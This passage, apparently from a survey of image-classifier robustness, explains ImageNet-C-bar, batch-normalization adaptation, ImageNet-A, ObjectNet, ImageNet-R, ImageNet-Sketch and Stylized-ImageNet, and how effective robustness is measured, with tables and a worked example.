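If augmentations help mainly with corruptions that look like them, a high score on ImageNet-C may be a poor predictor of robustness to other distortions. Mintun and colleagues tested this with ImageNet-C̄ ("ImageNet-C-bar"), a set of ten corruptions chosen to differ from those in ImageNet-C. They wrote 30 new corruptions, drew 100,000 candidate sets of ten, and kept only the sets on which an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost the same error as on ImageNet-C. They then picked the corruptions that contributed most to the distance from the original 15. They made the selection using only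 a network with default augmentation, before looking at results for any of the methods under test.

The final ten are blue noise, plasma noise, brown noise, Perlin noise, single-frequency noise, concentric sine waves, a checkerboard, sparkles, inverse sparkles and a refraction effect like light through water. Like the originals, each has five severities. The table gives ResNet-50's plain average errors with the corruptions applied in memory, so they are not comparable with mCE. The last column gives the reduction in error compared with default augmentation.

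| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C̄ (%) | Reduction, old and new set (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default augmentation | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment (learned mix of image operations) | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1, 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (repainted training images) | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7, 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8, 1.1 |
| AugMix (overlaid altered copies) | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9, 5.3 |
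| ANT (noise learned to be as harmful as possible) | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3, 3.8 |
| DeepAugment (distortion by a second network) | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5, 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1, 9.4 |

Every augmentation method did worse on the new set. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix still led, but its advantage over default augmentation fell by almost half. Patch Gaussian and AugMix tied on ImageNet-C but were 4 points apart on ImageNet-C̄, where Patch Gaussian was barely better than default augmentation. The last three rows use networks that the methods' inventors trained with other settings, so small differences between those rows and the others mean little.

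The new corruptions are not simply harder, since networks whose robustness comes mainly from something other than augmentation did not consistently do worse on them. The error of a small vision transformer fell from 44.5% to 41.1%, while that of a large network pre-trained on Instagram images rose from 38.1% to 39.2%.

The results still depend heavily on which corruptions are in the set. All the methods did much better than the baseline on blue noise, which resembles impulse noise even though it counted as different under the distance measure. Without blue noise and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for default augmentation. The leading combination reduced the error on single-frequency noise from 79.0% to 48.0%, but it reduced the error on inverse sparkles only from 76.7% to 74.3%.

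Mintun and colleagues compare the list of corruptions to a dataset with only 15 examples. A method tuned on so few examples needs to be tested on different ones, and the four official hold-out corruptions are too similar to the original 15 for that. The paper's results also suggest that methods with many varied operations handle new corruptions better than methods built around one kind of distortion, since a varied mix is more likely to contain something close to them.

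### Recomputing batch statistics on the corrupted images

It is also possible to improve the score without any retraining, by updating the means and variances stored in a network's batch normalization layers. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, recomputed these statistics on batches of corrupted images, without using any labels. When there are only a few test images, they blend the two sources:

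mean = N/(N + n) × training mean + n/(N + n) × test mean

Here n is the number of test images, and N sets how much weight the training statistics get. The variance follows the same rule. With N = 16 and eight test images, the test statistics get a third of the weight.

| ResNet-50 trained with | mCE, stored statistics | mCE, 8 test images | mCE, thousands of test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images (vanilla training) | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
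| Stylized-ImageNet | 69.3 | 61.5 | 59.5 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| ANT | 63.4 | 56.1 | 53.6 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |

The vanilla network's mCE improved by 14.5 points, about twice the improvement from training on stylized images, and its average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. AugMix, which had ranked behind ANT, moved ahead of it. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently found large gains from the same technique. Scores with recomputed statistics are therefore not comparable with scores from the standard protocol, in which the network classifies each image on its own.

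The gain depends on the test images in a batch sharing the same corruption. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities together, recomputing the normalization statistics reduced the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. The method suits a car in a long sandstorm or a hospital scanner with its own image quality, but it would help little on a website that receives photographs from many sources.

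Recomputing the statistics also helped less when the training data were more varied. A large network pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images went from an mCE of 51.7 to 51.6, and an even larger one got worse, from 45.7 to 47.3. Schneider and colleagues suggest that very large training sets already remove much of the mismatch.

ResNet-50 networks that replaced batch normalization with other ways of stabilising training had an mCE of about 72, better than the ordinary version but much worse than the version with recomputed statistics.

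### Distortions the score leaves out

ImageNet-C was designed to test networks on many common kinds of image damage, which makes it hard to do well with a narrow fix. When Hendrycks and Dietterich removed noise from images before classifying them, ResNet-50's mCE worsened from 76.7 to 82.1. The filter probably also erased fine detail from images that had no noise. In Ford and colleagues' tests, training with noise reduced accuracy on fog and low contrast when the corruptions were applied in memory. Adversarial training caused similar drops in accuracy on small images.

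*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C contains no rotations, shifts or partly hidden objects. Hendrycks and Dietterich covered rotations and shifts in a companion set, ImageNet-P, which measures how often a network changes its prediction as an image is altered slightly from frame to frame. ResNet-18 changed its top-ranked class between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time when the image was gradually rescaled.

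The five severities also don't cover the full range of corruption strengths. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) measures how much each corruption visibly changes an image, with larger values for greater change. ImageNet-C has no defocus-blurred images below 0.2 or above 0.8 on this scale. Two networks with the same average over the five severities could therefore behave differently at strengths between or beyond them.

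mCE also weights all 15 corruptions equally, regardless of how often they occur. Someone building a camera for use in fog would care far more about the fog CE than the frosted glass CE, so the individual CEs would be more useful to them than the average. ImageNet-C is also built from the validation images, so an image with a wrong label keeps it in all 75 corrupted copies.

Scores have improved a great deal. Mao and colleagues report an mCE of 31.4 for a large vision transformer, less than half that of ResNet-50. Web images used for training may already contain many of these distortions, so later test sets such as LAION-C use more unusual ones.

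Mintun and colleagues note that two studies from 2020, one by Taori and colleagues, reached conflicting conclusions about how well gains on synthetic corruptions transfer to real images. They suggest that transfer depends on how closely the synthetic corruptions resemble the real ones, and that this resemblance could differ between the two studies. They did not test this explanation on real photographs.

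## Test sets of hard, unusual and restyled images

Every image in ImageNet-C is a validation photograph with damage added. The object, its position and its surroundings stay the same, so the score gives little information about how a classifier handles a chair lying on its side or a lighthouse in a cartoon. Five other test sets cover such cases. Four consist of newly collected pictures: ImageNet-A (difficult photographs), ObjectNet (household objects in unusual positions), ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) and ImageNet-Sketch (drawings). The fifth, Stylized-ImageNet, consists of ImageNet images repainted by a program.

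### Scoring with only the shared classes

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each cover 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet. A network trained on ImageNet produces a score for each of the 1,000 classes. On a set with 200 classes, researchers therefore ignore the other 800 scores and take the class with the highest remaining score as the prediction.

The reason lies in how the classes were chosen. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, who built ImageNet-A, wanted every mistake to be a glaring one, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle. They avoided classes that are hard to tell apart, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers. If a network can answer with any of the 1,000 classes, the fine distinctions they tried to exclude come back. An invented example with five photographs shows the effect:

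| Photograph of | Top class out of 1,000 | Top class out of ImageNet-A's 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Lynx | Tabby cat (wrong) | Lynx (right) |
| Acoustic guitar | Electric guitar (wrong) | Acoustic guitar (right) |
| Mushroom | Mushroom (right) | Mushroom (right) |
| School bus | Ambulance (wrong) | Ambulance (wrong) |
| Garter snake | Stone wall (wrong) | Cliff (wrong) |
| Accuracy | 20% | 60% |

Tabby cat, electric guitar and stone wall are not among the 200 classes. When its predictions are not restricted to those classes, the same network scores 20% instead of 60% on the same photographs.

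The reference score should cover the same classes as the test set. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) measured a ResNet-50 at 92.1% on validation images from the 200 classes of ImageNet-R and 36.1% on ImageNet-R itself, a drop of 56 points. Subtracting 36.1% from the roughly 76% that an ordinary ResNet-50 scores on all 1,000 validation classes would give a drop of only 40 points and greatly understate the effect of the shift. ImageNet-A uses a different group of 200 classes, so it needs its own reference score.

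### ImageNet-A: photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong

To build ImageNet-A, Hendrycks, Zhao and their co-workers downloaded photographs from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a website where people post and identify pictures of wildlife. They ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each picture. They discarded a picture if either network classified any crop correctly, or came close by giving the correct class a confidence above 15%.

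Some confusions, such as Persian cat for lynx, were very common among the remaining pictures, so the team limited each confusion to 15 pictures in a shortlist. Graduate students who had memorised the classes then picked clear pictures that showed only one class. The final set contains 7,500 unaltered photographs.

For dragonflies, the team started with 81,413 pictures. The ResNet-50 filter removed the 89% that the networks handled well enough, leaving 8,925. The limit on repeated confusions reduced these to 1,452, and the students chose 80. A score of 2% on ImageNet-A does not mean that a network fails on 98% of the photographs people take, because the test contains only pictures selected in a search for failures.

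Published ResNet-50 scores on this set also differ because of the filter. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) tested a pre-trained ResNet-50, presumably the one that Hendrycks's team had used as a filter, and got exactly 0%. A new ResNet-50 that Hendrycks's team trained scored 2.17%, and the one that Xie and colleagues tested scored 3.1%. Random guessing among 200 classes would score 0.5%.

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate images and found several recurring mistakes. Networks rely on colour and texture, and they treat frequent backgrounds as part of the object, so they associate wood with nails and snow with shovels. They also apply labels too broadly, for example labelling bicycles, or even plain circles, as tricycles. After fine-tuning on 80% of ImageNet-A, a ResNet-50 still classified less than 2% of the remaining images correctly.

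### The bend in the curve

Taori and colleagues plotted their models' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their validation accuracy on the same 200 classes. The plot bends sharply at the validation accuracy of a ResNet-50. Models below that point score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above it, each additional point of validation accuracy corresponds to at least eight more points on ImageNet-A.

Filtering out the images that one network classifies correctly leaves weaker networks with scores near zero and stronger ones with much higher scores. Suppose a team downloads 1,000 photographs, a ResNet-50 classifies 900 correctly, and the other 100 become the test set. A weaker network classifies 850 of the 1,000 correctly, but 845 of those were discarded, so it scores 5%. A stronger network classifies 930 correctly, of which 895 were discarded, so it scores 35%, although it is only 3 points better than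 the ResNet-50 on the full collection. The test magnifies the difference because it leaves out nearly all the images on which the two networks agree.

Part of the factor of eight comes from the horizontal axis, which shows accuracy on the 200 easy-to-separate classes. Ordinary networks already get 90% or more on these classes, so a model can beat a ResNet-50 by less than ten points. The slope is gentler when the horizontal axis is validation accuracy on all 1,000 classes. An EfficientNet-B7 with a validation accuracy of 84.4% gets 38.1% on ImageNet-A, about 36 points more than the freshly trained ResNet-50. Its validation accuracy is about 8 points higher, so each point of validation accuracy still corresponds to between four and five points on ImageNet-A.

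Below the bend, the ranking of models on ImageNet-A means little. AlexNet scores 1.77% and ResNet-18 only 1.15%, although ResNet-18 is far more accurate on ordinary images. ResNet-18 is closer in design to the network used to filter the images, so it probably shares more of that network's mistakes.

For Hendrycks's team, the important result is that images chosen to fool one ResNet-50 also fool networks that played no part in the choice. DenseNet-121 scores 2.2%, and even DeiT-small, a vision transformer, scores only 19.1%. Taori's team instead emphasises how fast later models caught up. It compares the set with Swag, a test of everyday reasoning about text whose builders had also filtered out questions that existing models could answer. When Swag was published, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

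Both observations are correct. Filtering against one model finds real weaknesses that similar models of the time share, but it makes a test hard mainly for models like that one. A large gain on such a test may also come from a small gain in ordinary accuracy. Measuring robustness beyond what the gain in ordinary accuracy explains requires a baseline, which the idea of effective robustness provides.

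### Crowded scenes in ImageNet-A

The photographs in ImageNet-A are also hard because of how the object is framed and what surrounds it. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) compared them with ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same classes. In ImageNet-A the object is often small, the background is cluttered, and the setting can be unusual, such as a stingray lying on a beach. The researchers also took 100 images at random and used a method that highlights the image regions behind a prediction. In about 70% of the misclassified pictures, the highlighted region did not overlap the object.

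Ten volunteers then cut out the objects by hand. The table shows accuracy with the same networks before and after cropping.

| Network | Whole image (%) | Cropped object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0 | 25.2 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9 | 34.8 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1 | 49.3 |

The ResNet-50 row exaggerates the effect. The pictures were chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them, so almost any change to them can only raise its score. The other two rows are more reliable, and they also show gains of more than 10 points. Cropping removes the background but also enlarges the object. When Li and colleagues kept the object at roughly its original size, ResNet-50 reached 16.9% instead of 25.2%, so removing the background accounts for about two thirds of its gain.

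The volunteers set aside 127 images (1.7% of the set) because they showed objects of several classes or because the volunteers could not find the labelled object even when they knew the label. One picture labelled "pug" also contains a Rottweiler, and one labelled "ambulance" has no ambulance in it. The rate is low for a set built by looking for mistakes, probably because the images were selected by hand over months.

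Hendrycks's team estimates that its own students classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. Li's team tested two trained people on 600 cropped images from a harder subset, where a ResNet-50 fails even when given only the cropped object. They scored 79.5% and 76.7%, and both failed to recognise the same 47 images. The realistic ceiling for accuracy on ImageNet-A is therefore somewhat below 100%, but far above what networks trained only on ImageNet had reached by then.

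### ObjectNet: household objects in unusual positions

Photographs posted online mostly show objects in their usual positions and settings, such as an upright chair or a teapot on a table. A network can use these regularities as shortcuts. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) tried to remove them by controlling how the pictures were taken. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk to photograph objects in their own homes. A phone app randomly assigned each picture one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 object orientations. It described the object in words, without an example picture, and drew a box on the screen for the worker to align the object with.

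The ObjectNet team received 95,824 pictures from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000. In 23% of the submissions, workers without the right object had photographed a picture of it on a screen. ObjectNet has 313 classes, but an ImageNet classifier can only be tested on the 113 that are also in ImageNet. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), these contain 18,574 images, just over a third of the dataset.

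On the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, six networks, from AlexNet to the much stronger PNASNet, scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on validation images. A ResNet-152 classified 29% of the ObjectNet images correctly. Better networks did better on ObjectNet, but the gap hardly narrowed. The curve of ObjectNet accuracy against validation accuracy has no bend, unlike ImageNet-A's, because no network was used to choose the images.

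It is less certain that the three controls cause the drop. Barbu and colleagues ranked the conditions for each class from best to worst, averaged over classes, and found differences of about 15 points between rooms, 20 between orientations and 15 between camera angles. They report that accuracy would mostly return to its ImageNet level if only the favourable conditions were kept. But ranking conditions by their results exaggerates the differences between them. Each shared class has about 164 images, or 41 per room. At 29% accuracy, a score on 41 images has a standard deviation of about 7 points from chance alone, so the best and worst of four equally difficult rooms would typically differ by 10 to 15 points. The difference between rooms is therefore weak evidence that the room affects accuracy, but the overall drop does not depend on this ranking.

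Retraining suggests that ObjectNet images differ from ImageNet's in a way that a network does not learn quickly. When the ResNet-152's last layer was retrained on 8 labelled ObjectNet images per class, its accuracy rose from 29% to 39%, and with 64 images per class it reached 50%. On other datasets, 8 images per class typically add about 37 points. Barbu and colleagues ran this experiment as a one-time exception, since the licence forbids adjusting a model's parameters on ObjectNet. They also put a red border one pixel wide around each image to help people detect ObjectNet images in training sets. Testers must remove the border.

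Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, disputed the size of the drop. His main complaint is that Barbu's team applied classifiers to whole scenes containing several objects, though Taori and colleagues describe his criticism as one of label quality. A network that answers "table" for a picture of a teapot on a table has not necessarily failed to recognise the teapot. When Borji isolated the labelled object, accuracy rose by around 20–30% in his own runs, and he recovered around 10–15% of the performance loss Barbu's team had reported. He still concluded that networks do very badly on ObjectNet.

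Barbu's team describes the objects in ObjectNet images as centred and rarely hidden, with many backgrounds "not particularly cluttered". *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* contrasts ImageNet scenes, which often show a single isolated object, with ObjectNet images that contain several. The human score of about 95% does not show which description is right, because the seven people tested were asked which objects were present in the scene, whereas the network's single top-ranked class has to match the label.

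ObjectNet is also limited to objects that people can pick up and turn at home. It contains no animals, although ImageNet has 120 dog breeds alone, so it doesn't test a classifier on a large share of the ImageNet classes.

### ImageNet-R: paintings, toys and other renditions

ImageNet's original instructions allowed only photographs, not paintings or drawings. Some evidently got through, since Volkov and colleagues included a "rendition" tag when they relabelled the validation images. ImageNet-R consists entirely of renditions, with 30,000 images showing objects from 200 classes as cartoons, graffiti, embroidery, origami, sculptures, tattoos, toys or video game graphics.

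Hendrycks and colleagues searched mainly on Flickr, with queries such as "lighthouse cartoon". Mechanical Turk workers removed wrong results using an adapted version of the ImageNetV2 interface, and graduate students checked the pictures again. The team chose classes for which renditions are easy to find, so "strawberry" qualified more easily than "radiator".

The gap for a ResNet-50 is 56 points, as noted above. The set is natural in that nobody altered the pictures to test networks. It tests recognition of objects whose material and surface have changed, but it does not isolate texture, since a cartoon dog has different proportions from a real one and a tattoo has skin as its background. Nobody controlled the mix of styles, which varies from class to class.

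Some training methods narrowed the gap while leaving ordinary accuracy on the 200 classes almost unchanged:

| ResNet-50 trained with | Error on the 200 ImageNet classes (%) | Error on ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 7.9 | 63.9 |
| Ten times more labelled photographs (ImageNet-21K) | 7.0 | 62.8 |
| Stylized images | 8.9 | 58.5 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 |

Training on extra photographs barely helped, probably because the larger ImageNet collection was gathered under the same rule against drawings. A network pre-trained on Instagram pictures can do better, but Instagram contains many renditions, so Hendrycks's team does not count that gain as evidence that pre-training teaches a network to handle unfamiliar styles. The same objection applies even more strongly to current models trained on billions of web images.

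### ImageNet-Sketch

*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) released ImageNet-Sketch together with a training method that discourages a network's early layers from predicting the class from small patches. The set has 50,000 sketch-like images covering all 1,000 classes, like the validation set, so predictions need not be restricted to a subset of classes. A line drawing keeps an object's outline but drops most of its colour and texture, so the set tests shape more directly than ImageNet-R does.

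*Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) reports low scores for AlexNet. Two ordinarily trained versions got 10.3% and 12.0%, and the method of Wang and colleagues raised the second score to 13.1%. An AlexNet trained with stylized images got 17.6%, and one trained on images passed through random filters, which disturb texture but leave large shapes intact, got 18.1%. The two ordinary AlexNets differ by 1.7 points, which is more than the gain from Wang's method, so comparisons across papers need the same baseline.

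ImageNet-R includes drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, but leaves out its mirrored duplicates, completely black images and a "pirate ship" class that was collected incorrectly. Because of the duplicates, the 50,000 images in ImageNet-Sketch carry less information than 50,000 independent ones. Any network will also misclassify the black images. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch share drawings, so gains on both are not quite independent results.

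### Texture against shape

Stylized-ImageNet came out of an experiment on whether convolutional networks recognise objects by shape, as people do. Many researchers assumed that they did, assembling edges into parts and parts into objects. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* by comparing people and four networks on the same pictures.

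The experiments began with 160 objects on white backgrounds in 16 broad categories such as cat, bottle and truck. Networks and people recognised almost all of them in both colour and greyscale. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and worse still on edge drawings. This alone proves little, because the networks had not been trained on such pictures and any unfamiliar image can cause errors.

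The main experiment used 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture belong to different categories, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The researchers made them with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface appearance of another, and used only source images that all four networks had classified correctly. Each person saw a picture for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern meant to cut short further processing, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of the 16 categories. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. For the networks, the researchers mapped the 1,000 ImageNet classes to the same 16 categories.

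The score ignores answers that match neither cue:

shape share = (answers matching the shape) / (answers matching the shape or the texture)

| | Shape share (%) | Texture share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

ResNet-50 classifies the cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant with 64% confidence, while people see a cat. AlexNet, the weakest of the four networks on ImageNet, relied least on texture. Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the generated pictures were hard for everyone. The percentages exclude answers that matched neither shape nor texture, so they measure how often a network chose one cue over the other, not how often it was right.

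### Stylized-ImageNet

If ImageNet can be solved largely from texture, training on it does not require a network to learn shape. Geirhos's team therefore made a version of ImageNet in which texture does not help with classification. For each image, they picked one of 79,434 paintings at random and used a fast style transfer method to replace the image's texture with the painting's style. A lemur keeps its outline, but its fur may turn into brushstrokes. They restyled every training and validation image once.

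To check that networks could no longer classify the images by texture, they trained BagNets, which can only use small patches of an image. The table shows top-5 accuracy.

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet (%) | Trained on ImageNet, tested on Stylized (%) | Trained and tested on Stylized (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 16.4 | 79.0 |
| BagNet with 33-pixel patches | 86.4 | 4.2 | 48.9 |
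| BagNet with 9-pixel patches | 70.0 | 1.4 | 10.0 |

A network that uses only patches of 9 by 9 pixels gets 70% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, which suggests that local texture is often enough to classify those images. On the stylized images it gets 10%, even after training on them.

Training a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet raised the share of its decisions based on shape rather than texture from 22% to 81%, but lowered its top-1 accuracy on ordinary validation images from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on ordinary ones gave an accuracy of 76.7%, slightly better than the original network.

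As a test set, Stylized-ImageNet repaints the surface of pictures whose content is already known, so it isolates reliance on texture better than ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch. However, the repainting also alters colours, can blur the outlines it is supposed to preserve, and tends to add fine detail from the paintings. Geirhos's team suspects that this added detail is why networks trained on the set did worse than ordinary ones on blurred images. The repainted images also keep the validation labels, including the wrong ones.

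Reducing a classifier's reliance on texture helps more on some test sets than on others. Training on stylized images cut a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R by 5.4 points, but it raised accuracy by only 0.13 points on ImageNet-A, where images are often hard because of small objects and crowded backgrounds. Averaging the five sets below into one robustness score would hide such differences.

| Test set | Images and ImageNet classes | Source of the images | What it tests | Where it misleads |
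|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 7,500; 200 classes | Web photographs that ResNet-50 networks got wrong | Shared blind spots on real photographs | Exaggerates differences between models above a ResNet-50; crowded scenes |
| ObjectNet | 50,000, of which 18,574 in 113 shared classes | Workers' photographs at home, with random room, angle and orientation | Unusual positions and settings | Several objects per scene; only household items |
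| ImageNet-R | 30,000; 200 classes | Web pictures of art, toys and other renditions | Changed material and style | Uncontrolled mix of styles; web-trained models have seen renditions |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000; 1,000 classes | Sketch-like pictures | Shape with little colour or texture | Mirrored duplicates, black images and one wrong class |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 50,000; 1,000 classes | Validation images repainted in the style of paintings | Reliance on texture | Repainting also changes colours and outlines; inherits wrong labels |

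## Separating robustness from accuracy

A network can outscore another on any of these test sets simply because it classifies images better in general. Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hypothetical models:

| Model | Accuracy on the standard test set (%) | Accuracy on the shifted test set (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| B | 90 | 76 | 14 |

Model B scores higher on the shifted set but loses almost three times as much accuracy as model A, so Taori and colleagues would call model A more robust. As with relative mCE, the size of the drop alone is unreliable, since random guessing loses almost nothing. A fair comparison must account for how well an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy does on the shifted set.

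### Fitting a baseline

Taori and colleagues estimate this expected accuracy from many ordinary models:

1. Collect standard models, meaning networks trained only on the usual 1,000-class training set and without any method intended to make them robust.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on the validation set and on the shifted set, using the same classes for both.
3. Convert both accuracies to logits and plot each model as a point, with validation accuracy on the horizontal axis.
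4. Fit a straight line through the points.
5. Convert the line back to percentages. The result is the baseline β(x), the expected accuracy on the shifted set for a model with validation accuracy x.

The logit of an accuracy p is the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line in plain percentages must fail near the top. The logit scale has no upper limit and stretches high accuracies, so going from 90% to 95% covers about the same distance as going from 50% to 68%. Taori and colleagues chose this scale because it gave the best linear fits.

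Effective robustness, written ρ (rho), is the distance of a model f above or below the baseline. With acc₁ as the accuracy on the standard set and acc₂ as the accuracy on the shifted set,

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Suppose the shifted set in the example is ImageNetV2. A line through the five neural networks with ImageNetV2 scores in the table of Recht's results predicts about 69% for a model with 80% validation accuracy and about 82% for one with 90%. Model A is then 6 points above the baseline and model B is 6 points below it.

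Relative robustness, written τ (tau), measures what an intervention does to the accuracy of one particular model. If f′ is the model f after the intervention,

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Effective robustness alone can make a harmful intervention look good. Taori and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on images with simulated defocus blur. Its validation accuracy is only 31.9%, compared with 76.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is +1.3 points because it does slightly better there than expected for a network with such low validation accuracy. Its accuracy on ImageNetV2 is roughly 40 points lower than the ordinary network's, so its relative robustness is strongly negative. Relative robustness alone is also insufficient, because any change that improves a network in general will usually raise its accuracy on the shifted set too. A useful intervention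 should make both numbers positive.

### A worked example on ImageNet-R

The results of Hendrycks and colleagues on ImageNet-R are enough for a small version of this calculation. The baseline here comes from six ordinary networks, three ResNets and three ResNeXts (a variant of ResNet that splits each block into parallel paths). Their accuracy on the validation images of the 200 ImageNet-R classes runs from 92.1% to 93.8%, and their accuracy on ImageNet-R from 36.1% to 42.5%. For the ResNet-50, the two logits are

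logit(0.921) = ln(0.921 / 0.079) = 2.456

logit(0.361) = ln(0.361 / 0.639) = −0.571

With the same conversion for the other five networks, the best-fitting line is

logit(ImageNet-R accuracy) = 1.146 × logit(validation accuracy) − 3.384

A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix gets 92.0% on the validation images, which is a logit of 2.442. The line predicts a logit of 1.146 × 2.442 − 3.384 = −0.585, which converts back to 35.8%. The network gets 46.8%, so ρ is 46.8 − 35.8 = 11.0 points. The ordinary ResNet-50 gets 36.1%, so τ is 46.8 − 36.1 = 10.7 points. The other rows are calculated the same way.

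| ResNet-50 trained with | Validation accuracy, 200 classes (%) | Expected on ImageNet-R (%) | Actual on ImageNet-R (%) | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 92.0 | 35.8 | 46.8 | +11.0 | +10.7 |
| Stylized images | 91.1 | 32.8 | 41.5 | +8.7 | +5.4 |
| AugMix | 92.9 | 39.2 | 41.1 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| Ten times more labelled photographs | 93.0 | 39.7 | 37.2 | −2.5 | +1.1 |

AugMix and training on stylized images raise accuracy on ImageNet-R by about the same amount. We would expect most of AugMix's gain from its higher validation accuracy, but the network trained on stylized images gained on ImageNet-R despite getting worse on ordinary photographs. Training on extra photographs raised ImageNet-R accuracy by one point, less than we would expect from the improvement in accuracy on ordinary photographs.

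A baseline fitted to six similar networks is rough. Taori and colleagues fitted theirs to standard models ranging from AlexNet to EfficientNet and got 10.2 points for the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, close to the 11.0 here.

### 204 models in 213 test conditions

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, including 78 standard ones, 86 with a robustness intervention and 30 trained on much more data. The 213 test conditions included natural shifts, 38 types of corruption at five severities, stylized images and adversarial attacks.

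The table shows how closely the standard models followed a line on four natural shifts. The r² value is the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for, so 1.00 is a perfect fit.

| Test set | Images | r² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 re-collected photographs | 1.00 |
| ObjectNet | Household objects in unusual positions | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 1,109 video frames in 30 broad classes | 0.95 |
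| YTBB-Robust | 2,530 frames from YouTube videos in 24 broad classes | 0.83 |

The fit is weaker on YTBB-Robust, probably because its classes do not match ImageNet's well. Taori and colleagues also scored the two video sets more strictly, counting a frame as wrong if the network misclassified any of up to 20 similar neighbouring frames. ImageNet-A needs two lines, one for networks less accurate than a ResNet-50 and one for networks more accurate, because the trend bends at that accuracy.

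Most interventions left networks on the line. On ImageNetV2, the exceptions among accurate networks were mainly ones that had trained on more data, and even those gained little:

| Network | Training | Validation accuracy (%) | ρ on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | AugMix | 77.5 | −0.53 |
| ResNet-50 | DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.8 | −0.08 |
| ResNet-50 | Four ImageNet-C corruptions | 72.7 | +0.05 |
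| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2 | +2.09 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 1 billion Instagram images | 85.1 | +1.54 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | 300 million Google images | 88.3 | +1.11 |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million Google images | 79.2 | −0.23 |
| ResNet-101, three times as wide | Full ImageNet, 21,841 classes | 84.8 | −1.35 |

NoisyStudent has the smallest gap in accuracy between the validation set and ImageNetV2, at 7.5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for older networks. The baseline predicts a gap of 8.6 points for a network that accurate, so only 1.1 points of the improvement count as effective robustness. The rest comes with higher accuracy in general.

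Even 1.1 points may be too small to mean much. The study includes five ResNet-50s from different sources, all with ordinary training, and their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 varies by about that much, from −0.77 to +0.31. The baseline at NoisyStudent's 88.3% is also an extrapolation, because the most accurate standard model in the study gets 84.7% on the validation set.

To test whether the amount of data affects robustness, Taori and colleagues trained networks on between 1/2 and 1/32 of the ImageNet training images, and on subsets of 500, 250 and 125 classes. Accuracy changed, but the networks stayed on the same line. Larger datasets may help because they contain more varied pictures or better labels, or the benefit may appear only in datasets larger than ImageNet. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations because every subset came from ImageNet.

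Training on some corruptions improved both effective robustness (ρ) and relative robustness (τ) on YTBB-Robust. Training on JPEG-compressed images gave ρ = 5.4 and τ = 6.3, and training on greyscale images gave ρ = 6.9 and τ = 1.8. On ImageNetV2, however, the same two networks had effective robustness of −0.2 and +0.5. Adversarially trained networks often had positive effective robustness on the video sets, but usually not positive relative robustness.

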